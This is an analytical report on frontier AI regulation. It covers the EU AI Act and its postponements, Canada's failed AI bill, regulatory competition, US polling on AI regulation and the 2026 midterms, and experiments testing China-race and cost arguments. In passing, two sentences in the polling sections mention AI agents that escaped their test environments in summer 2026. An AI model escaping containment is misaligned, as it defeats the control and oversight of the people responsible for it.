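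### How the EU came to regulate frontier models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. The proposal regulated uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still under negotiation, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that build general-purpose models.

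That November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France worried about holding back Mistral, a promising French developer, and Germany had the same worry about Aleph Alpha. Blocking an EU law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. These three represented about 47%, so they needed only one more government.

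The compromise in December 2023 created two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

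The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict or withdraw a model, though developers do not need a licence before release. No American legislature has enacted a comparable power over frontier models. Part of the idea backed by France and its allies survived in a voluntary code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the act.

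The European Parliament passed the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. It helped that the frontier duties were part of a much larger bill that had already been negotiated for two years, and that both sides wanted to finish before the European elections in June. A separate frontier bill introduced in late 2023 would have given France, Germany and Italy more time to organise, and they would have risked less by blocking it.

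### What the EU postponed

Pressure to loosen the act began almost as soon as it became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission arguing that Europe was falling behind in technology partly because its rules were too burdensome. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Trump administration also objected to the code of practice.

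In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's rules on both frontier models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates for those rules.

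| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date under the May 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

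The EU mostly delayed the rules for businesses that build or use AI for sensitive purposes, so headlines about Europe delaying its AI law can mislead. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the general-purpose duties, but the original act set that deadline.

The delay also had a practical cause. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards for high-risk systems, but the bodies writing them were late. The competitiveness argument still mattered, because the Commission could have hurried the standards or published temporary guidance instead of moving the dates by more than a year.

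American pressure is a less convincing explanation. The frontier duties fall mainly on American companies, so if Washington had got its way, they should have been the first to go. The high-risk rules affect many more European firms, which were among those asking for relief. Washington was also fighting EU laws on online content and on competition in digital markets, and may have cared about those more.

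### Canada's lost bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics complained that the government had not consulted the public first. They also objected that the industry minister, who was responsible for promoting the industry, would enforce the act. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

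The Liberals did not have a majority, so opposition members could outvote them in committee. In 2024 the committee was still working through the privacy part of the bill, and a dispute over unrelated government documents paralysed the full House of Commons that autumn. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill. The House could have revived the bill in a new session, but an election that April ruled that out.

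Canada's AI act failed without being voted down, probably more because it was tied to a contested privacy bill than because of fear of losing investment. There is little sign that such fear stopped it. Being part of a large bill had helped the EU's frontier duties pass, but Canada's AI rules had to wait for members to settle their arguments about privacy.

The new government under Mark Carney did not rush to replace it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June 2025 that the country had emphasized warnings and regulation too much and should concentrate on the economic benefits. He did not rule out new rules, but said the old act would not return in full. Later that month Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax was unrelated to AI safety, but the episode showed how much a dispute with Washington about technology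 could hurt Canada.

### Regulatory competition

These governments often cited one another to explain their caution about regulating. The theory of regulatory competition holds that each government keeps its rules light because it fears losing investment to the others. This can leave all of them worse off. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points if both regulate and 1 point if neither does. If only one regulates, it gets 0 because companies leave, and the other gets 4. Each country does better by not regulating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3.

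Britain fits the theory best. Lord Young, a Conservative, told the Lords in June that heavy-handed rules would put the country at a competitive disadvantage and threaten its third place in AI. Anonymous Labour sources said ministers had similar worries. The theory also predicts that a government in this position will seek an agreement that binds its rivals. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But a government that simply did not want to regulate might make the same offer, because negotiations take a long time and usually require little of the host.

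Canada is a weaker example of competition deterring regulation, which may explain why its government did not bring the act back but not why the act died. In the tax dispute, Canada gave way to a direct threat to its trade, which is coercion rather than competition. The two can look alike from outside, but a global agreement to regulate would help only with competition, because a government that fears American tariffs would still face that threat after its other rivals had agreed.

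The EU is the clearest counterexample to the theory, because it regulated frontier developers before any rival did. The theory explains why France and Germany tried to protect their own developers and why the Commission later worried about competitiveness, but not why the frontier duties remained in place when the high-risk rules were delayed. Frontier laboratories are few and rich and can choose where to build, so under the theory a government competing for their investment would have offered them relief first.

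The duties may have survived partly because companies can't escape them by moving. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that the EU can regulate foreign companies because they would rather comply than lose customers in such a large market. Companies can still delay products or build data centres elsewhere, so the EU loses something by regulating, but much less than the theory assumes.

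Britain's market is smaller, and a company might be more willing to leave it. Lord Black, who chairs a newspaper trade body, argued in the June debate that fears of companies leaving are exaggerated. He cited Google, which had just given publishers more control over how it uses their work after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. This is one example from someone whose industry benefited, and the requirements were modest compared with a power to block a model's release.

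A British bill could also copy the EU's frontier duties. Most of the main developers already have to follow those duties in Europe, so a matching British law would add little work, as happened with Illinois's SB 315. Fear of losing investment is therefore a poor argument against that kind of bill. It is a stronger argument against the power to pause training that Byrne's committee wants, because a company could avoid a pause by training in another country.

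## What polls show about voters' wishes and priorities

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, yet Congress has passed no restriction on frontier developers. The distinction between preference (which side voters favour) and salience (how much an issue affects their choice of candidate) helps explain this gap. A politician can safely disappoint a large majority if nearly all of its members will vote based on other issues.

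### Which side voters favour

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little" and 8% "too much". Even among the few who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% said "too little". The centre asked again between 16 June and 19 July, mostly interviewing the same people, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% said "too little", a rise small enough to be due to chance.

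Other pollsters ask about the pace of development. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026). In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the escapes of AI agents came between the two polls but seem to have had little effect on the majority view, perhaps because most people already wanted more caution.

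The size of the party gap depends on the poll.

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February to March | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg, June to July | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| YouGov, May to June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, published in October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

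YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question, but the partisan gap was five points in one poll and about 25 in the other. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. The pollsters also recruit people differently, which alone could explain part of the difference between the polls. In every row of the table, about half or more of Republicans wanted more caution than Trump does.

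Concern about extinction is also common. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Someone only mildly worried could answer "somewhat concerned", though, and the question did not cover what anyone should do about the threat. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about as many people (7 in 10) expected AI to cut jobs.

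### How wording, sponsors and limited knowledge affect the answers

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 chose a careful approach to AI development that manages risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). That is well above AP-NORC's 64%, probably in part because Fox offered no middle answer and few people object to being careful.

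Questions about halting development are even more sensitive to wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But when CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Someone could consistently give both answers, since a conditional pause is not a permanent stop. Neither result is good evidence of support for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would also ban superintelligence.

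Sponsored polls warrant caution, but the sponsor's politics do not always predict the result. In two polls on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models, the choice of answers mattered more than who paid. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which wants stricter AI rules, commissioned a July poll of 2,202 registered voters. Only 29% said communities should limit construction, because 42% chose a middle option that accepted data centres under stronger rules. In August, ITIF, a think tank that usually defends the technology industry, asked people whether they would rather leave a site undeveloped than have a data centre on it. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 56% of people planning to vote Democratic and 44% of those planning to vote Republican said they would.

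Voters are much less sure who should regulate AI. Annenberg's spring survey offered two choices: 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were unsure. Fox's poll offered more choices, and voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). So neither side of the preemption debate has a clear public mandate.

Limited knowledge is one reason for this uncertainty. Nearly a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. Using AI may not help much. A Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026 found that use seemed to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 2026).

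Still, people's answers are not random. Annenberg compared each person's two answers about AI's future impact on the country and found a correlation of 0.64, whereas random answers would give one near zero. Voters do seem to want more regulation in general. But regulation could mean requiring developers to publish a safety framework or requiring them to get a licence, and these polls don't show which of them voters want.

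### How much AI weighs in the vote

Estimates of AI's salience in 2026 range from 2% to more than half, depending mainly on how the pollster asked.

The lowest figure comes from an experiment in Pew Research Center's (2026) survey of 6–12 July, which asked people which single issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Half the sample, 1,793 people, answered in their own words, and 2% of them named technology or AI. The other half chose from a short list that included healthcare but not AI. Of these, 19% chose healthcare, compared with 4% of those who answered in their own words. Listing an issue can evidently raise its share several times over, so AI would probably have scored well above 2% if Pew had listed it.

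By October, AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), with 44% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote. Respondents could call any number of issues very important, and the percentages imply that the average voter chose about eight, so the 44% is much weaker evidence that voters prioritize AI than it first seems.

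AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October what the next Congress should treat as a high priority. Around 4 in 10 registered voters picked new AI laws, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Twice as many picked living costs, the top item in Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities*. Congressional staff had expected even less interest in AI. Only 6% of the senior staff surveyed in spring for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

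### The November exit polls

Voters rated AI as more important in exit polls than in other polls. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in NBC's poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

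These two findings may not be independent, because networks often share polling data. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that the polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations.

The AP's poll helps explain the networks' high figure because it separated factors voters called "crucial" from those they called "major". Only about a quarter of voters called AI crucial, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). If the networks combined the two answers, at least half of the voters in their "over half" would be people who considered AI important but not crucial. About 9 in 10 voters called the cost of living either crucial or major.

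| What the pollster asked, 2026 | AI | Economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|
| Name one issue for candidates to discuss, with no list (July) | 2% | 27% |
| Is each issue very important to your vote? (October) | 44% | 84% |
| Should this be a high priority for Congress? (October) | About 40% | 80% |
| Was this at least a major factor in your vote? (November) | Over 50% | About 90% |

Some of the rise between July and November may be real, since AI agents escaped their test environments that summer and candidates campaigned on data centres in the autumn. But no pollster in the table repeated the same question, so the table cannot separate changes in public interest from changes in wording. AI trails the economy by a wide margin on every measure. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor* reports that when voters had to choose one top issue on election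 day, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving at most about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

### Data centres and frontier risk

The exit polls also don't separate concern about frontier AI from opposition to data centres. A voter angry about a data centre near their home and a voter afraid of human extinction could both say that AI and data centres had influenced their vote.

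The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, to 61%, while views of AI and its regulation barely changed.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28% of respondents, noise and other effects on their quality of life by 15%, and higher utility bills by 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and some of them wanted proof of safety before wider use.

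Some analysts think the local complaints reflect broader concerns. Seb Wride, whose polling company did the ITIF survey, sees data centres as the most visible part of an argument about how fast to develop AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects them to resentment of billionaires and inequality. Both could be partly right, but Annenberg's results count against Wride's explanation, because opposition rose without a rise in general worry about AI.

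A law on electricity prices or building permits could satisfy many of these voters without restricting any model. Politicians who want credit for acting on AI therefore have an easier option than a frontier safety bill.

### Why broad support need not produce a law

Suppose a state has a million voters, and 650,000 want more AI regulation while 350,000 do not. If 2% of each side would change their vote over a frontier AI bill, a senator who supports it gains 13,000 votes and loses 7,000, a net gain of 6,000 votes, or 0.6% of the electorate. A company that dislikes the bill could cancel that gain by paying for advertisements on crime or taxes that turn 6,000 voters against the senator. If 10% of each side would change their vote, the net gain rises to 30,000, and opposing the bill becomes politically dangerous.

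Opponents of restrictions also need less from politicians than supporters do. NDTV Profit points out that a determined group can block or dilute a federal bill far more easily than advocates can pass one. Supporters need voters in many states to care about the issue at once.

Voter pressure is weakest on Senate Republicans, whose votes sponsors need to end a filibuster. In Pew's October poll, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. A Republican senator may know that most of the party's voters want more regulation but still expect few of them to punish a vote against it.

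A clear difference between the parties on AI would give voters a reason to choose between them on the issue, but voters mostly do not see one yet. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. But if Democrats made frontier safety their own issue, Republicans might unite against it, and a bill restricting frontier AI would lose the votes it needs in the Senate. A serious accident with identifiable victims could make voters in both parties care more about AI at the same time, which is why advocates put so much weight on such events.

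Legislators may also act before voters care deeply. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that they try to anticipate opinions a challenger or a news story could later arouse. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects this to happen with AI, telling NDTV Profit that legislators will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the industry's spending. Some measures also need little public pressure. For example, party leaders agreed to put chip export controls into the defence bill without any sign that many voters had asked for them.

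### What the midterm result can show

Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The best evidence is the ballot measures, because voters decided a single question in each. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo count 41 measures to limit data centres or related construction, of which 40 passed, including a ban in Ohio. Voters sent a strong message about data centres, but none of the measures the researchers describe concerned the safety of frontier models.

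The congressional results are much harder to interpret, because Democrats gained across the country and voters had many reasons to turn against the president's party. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump, with most voters critical of his tariffs, his immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. About 4 in 10 said they voted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

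A swing this general can make almost any campaign message look successful. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres central to his campaign, but Democrats also won in places where they campaigned on other subjects. Suppose Democrats gained six points on average, and those who campaigned on AI gained seven. Only the extra point could be evidence that the message worked, and even that might reflect better candidates or a choice to campaign on AI where the issue was already popular. Wins by candidates backed by AI safety donors are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

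In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with Democratic support after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is useful evidence that the issue may have helped Democrats, but the survey measured voting intentions three months before the election. It also cannot show which came first, since people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres.

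The CBS exit poll suggests that the effect was limited. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, and most of them voted Republican anyway.

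## Whether economic and China-race arguments change minds

Voters put little pressure on politicians over frontier AI, so officials have room to act on other considerations. Opponents of restrictions mostly make economic arguments to them, saying that restrictions would give China the lead, burden companies with conflicting state rules, drive away investment and hurt small firms. Economists have tried to estimate some of these costs, and political scientists have tested in experiments whether such arguments change people's minds.

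### The race argument

The race argument starts from the belief that advanced AI will decide which country is strongest. If the first country to build it gains a lasting military and economic advantage, falling a few months behind could matter for decades. American restrictions would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. On this view, a Chinese lead is a bigger danger than anything an American company might release by mistake.

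Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives many examples of the China-race argument in use. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and used the rivalry to justify requests as different as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

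The Transformer article replies that China is not racing towards the same goal. China's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Chinese developers also spend far less. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer is not a neutral source, because its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risk.

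This reply has limits, because a company could catch up without a government plan, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Even a country that wanted AI mainly for its factories would gain any hacking abilities that came with better models.

A better reply to the race argument is that restrictions differ in how much they slow developers. A halt would slow American developers and a licensing requirement might, but publishing a safety framework need not delay a release. People have used the race argument even against light requirements. David Sacks said Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American AI companies, though its main requirement for frontier developers was to report on their training and safety tests.

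### The patchwork argument

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that a company operating nationwide must in practice obey the strictest state law. Legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, so a business could not easily predict its obligations. Sacks described the states as "going in fifty different directions".

Few of those bills became laws that bind companies. Hayden cites a count of 26 out of 1,136 in 2025. Roney classified 3,124 state AI bills in a research note and found that one in four would only set up task forces, studies or similar measures. But 61.7% were regulatory, so companies are right that there is interest in regulating them.

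State laws on frontier AI are more alike than state AI laws in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the California and New York laws have almost the same scope. Some of this similarity is deliberate. Democratic legislators from several states share and adapt bill language in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). The laws still differ in some ways, such as Illinois's audit requirement, but a developer can meet all three states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

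Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. The Chamber starts from a similar premise. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they face roughly one set of rules rather than fifty. They can still reasonably object that nobody in Texas or Ohio elected the California legislators who write those rules, but that objection is about who should govern AI more than about compliance costs.

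### Investment and smaller firms

Fear of losing investment influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Britain's reluctance to legislate. Crenshaw and Richards estimate that extending Colorado's law on automated decisions nationwide would slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and could eliminate 92,000 jobs. These businesses mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the estimate does not show whether a frontier laboratory would move.

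Moving out of New York would not exempt a developer from the RAISE Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. As with the EU's AI Act, a company could avoid the law only by giving up customers in the jurisdiction.

Smaller firms have a different complaint. Cicero Institute's *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It* argues that state rules favour large companies, which already have lawyers and compliance departments. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. S&P Global reports that Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, raised a similar objection to the RAISE Act's requirements for foundation models.

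Frontier laws exempt small firms from most duties. Few small firms could reach the compute threshold anyway, since a training run that large would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open-source projects have a better case for objecting. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) points out that these projects don't fit ordinary models of ownership, which makes it harder to decide who should file a report.

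### What the cost estimates cover

| Estimate | Rule behind it | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 | Colorado's law on automated decisions, applied nationwide | The whole economy |
| Nearly $16,000 a year per small firm | California's rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions | Small businesses in California |
| 17.22% of the cost of building a system | Regulation of AI systems, in an EU-funded study | Builders of regulated systems |
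| About 333 hours a year per company | A proposed federal reporting rule | Up to 15 frontier developers and operators of large computing clusters |

Only the last estimate concerns frontier AI. The first, the Chamber's, depends on a forecast by the Common Sense Institute (2025) that Colorado's law would reduce the state's productivity by 1%. The Chamber then modeled the effect of the same fall across the whole country. The law had not taken effect, so nobody had observed any fall in productivity.

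Much of the second estimate has little to do with AI. California's economists put the first-year cost of the new rules at about $3.4 billion, of which $2 billion was for cybersecurity audits.

The reporting rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have put Biden's reporting duty into practice. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, officials expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well resourced. The bureau estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided this by 15 to get 333 hours per company, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If the rule covered only five companies, each would spend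 1,000 hours.

Three industry groups told the bureau that its estimate was much too low. The head of a payments company put the cost at up to $815,500 a year, which is still less than 0.2% of revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These estimates are a weak check because the chatbots had no compliance records to work from. Official estimates are also unreliable. A federal review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

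Developers' costs also go beyond paperwork. Withdrawing a popular model for 19 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, could cost far more than filing reports for years. The available estimates suggest that disclosure duties are cheap for frontier developers, but they don't show that licences or correction orders would be.

### Economic arguments for restrictions

Supporters of restrictions make economic arguments too. Alex Bores argued that the RAISE Act would require few changes from most companies but would make sure none had "an economic incentive to cut corners", as quoted in AEI's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic*. A developer that skips safety tests can take customers from one that runs them, unless a law binds both. A Chinese competitor outside the law would weaken this protection, so the race argument is a serious reply.

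Liability could give companies a reason to prevent harm without officials having to specify how. Hayden describes state laws that stop developers and users of AI from avoiding responsibility by claiming a system acted autonomously. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident did $50 billion of damage and the developer was worth $10 billion, the victims would bear most of the loss and the developer would have too little reason to prevent it. This is an argument for requiring precautions when the possible harm is catastrophic.

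Another argument is that safety rules would make people more willing to use AI, as drug approval makes patients more willing to take medicines. This is plausible, but polls mostly measure support for regulating AI rather than willingness to use it.

Job losses are a concern on both sides of the debate over regulation. The Chamber warns that regulation will destroy jobs, while 41% of employed Americans in a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center were worried about losing work to AI. That worry may help a bill on layoffs or retraining more than one on frontier safety. Economic anxiety does not reliably produce regulation, since high unemployment was associated with fewer state AI laws in the years before ChatGPT.

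### Testing messages by random assignment

A poll can show that people who believe the race argument oppose regulation, but not that the argument changed their minds, because they may have opposed regulation already. If researchers randomly assign who reads a message, readers and non-readers should be alike on average beforehand, so a later difference in their views that is too large to be chance is probably due to the message.

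Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI race with China in a 2018 experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some Americans read a short article urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity. A control group read none of these. Everyone then answered separate questions about investing in military AI and cooperating with China.

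In an experiment that predates ChatGPT, a call to stay ahead of China had little effect on people's opinions. Only a warning about an arms race clearly changed them, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Many people saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, which may be why the call to stay ahead did not make them want less cooperation. The experiment is mainly of historical interest because of its age, and it did not ask about restrictions on developers.

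People's views on AI regulation can still change after a short message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive account reduced support for regulation. Some economic or practical arguments could therefore still work, despite the weak effect of the 2018 message.

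### The seven-country conjoint experiment

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

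One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 might want safety, dislike technology firms or prefer national rules. One choice can't separate these reasons, but choices between thousands of randomly mixed pairs can, because safety appears equally often with each of the other features. If people choose 560 of every 1,000 proposals that aim at safety and 440 of every 1,000 that aim at innovation, the 12-percentage-point gap is the effect of the purpose alone.

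The actual gap was also about 12 points, four times as large as the effect of who made the rules or at what level. The gap understates the preference for safety in a direct choice, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, the results imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time.

The preference was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Left–right ideology predicted neither general support for regulation nor the choice between safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions on inequality, public ownership and government responsibility, not party loyalty, so this result is consistent with the American party gaps in earlier surveys.

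About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. A bigger limitation is that the proposals did not mention frontier models or China. The experiment measured what people want before they hear opposing arguments, so it can't show how they would react to the race argument.

### A field experiment on legislators

Officials may respond differently from the public. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested officials' responses by working with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office was randomly assigned an email containing a story, expert information or only a description of the think tank. The emails with a story or expert information also emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

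Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better than expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the email with the plain description, 34% more would mean 13.4%. Competition attracted no more interest than ethics in either party.

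This is the best evidence here on real legislators, but it measures attention rather than persuasion. Staff might click on a story about China because they already agreed with it or were curious. The emails also went out in late 2021, before frontier AI was a major political issue.

### Whether a threat from China unites the parties

If the race argument united Americans more, it could help pass bills as well as block them. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu tested how warnings about China affected 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. One group read no warning. The other groups read the same warning about China's military, spying and trade practices, attributed to either the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts.

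The warnings increased support in both parties for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and less scientific exchange with China. It made little difference whose administration issued the warning. But the parties mostly moved in parallel, so the gaps between them stayed much the same, and neither came to like or trust the other more. *Us And Them* (2025) also found that vivid foreign threats on their own did not reduce polarisation.

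Warnings about China can thus build support for acting against China without making Americans more willing to compromise on other subjects. The chip controls fit this pattern, since leaders of both parties backed them while remaining divided over preemption. There is less reason to expect such warnings to settle the argument over the FRONTIER Act.

### Asking people to choose between safety and leadership

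Surveys seem to disagree about how much Americans care about winning, mainly because only some of them mention a cost.

| Survey | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | US leadership rates at least 6 out of 10 in importance | 72% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pew, June 2026 | US leadership is extremely or very important | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Prefer stricter rules even if China might take the lead | Majority | More supportive than Republicans | More for than against |
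| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race America must win. That conclusion is too strong, because the survey did not ask its 2,000 respondents to give anything up in exchange for leading. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults, did not mention a trade-off either. It also found that 43% of Democrats thought China was already ahead in AI, compared with 30% of Republicans. Republicans cared more about leading even though fewer of them thought America was behind, so fear of having lost the lead does not explain why they cared more.

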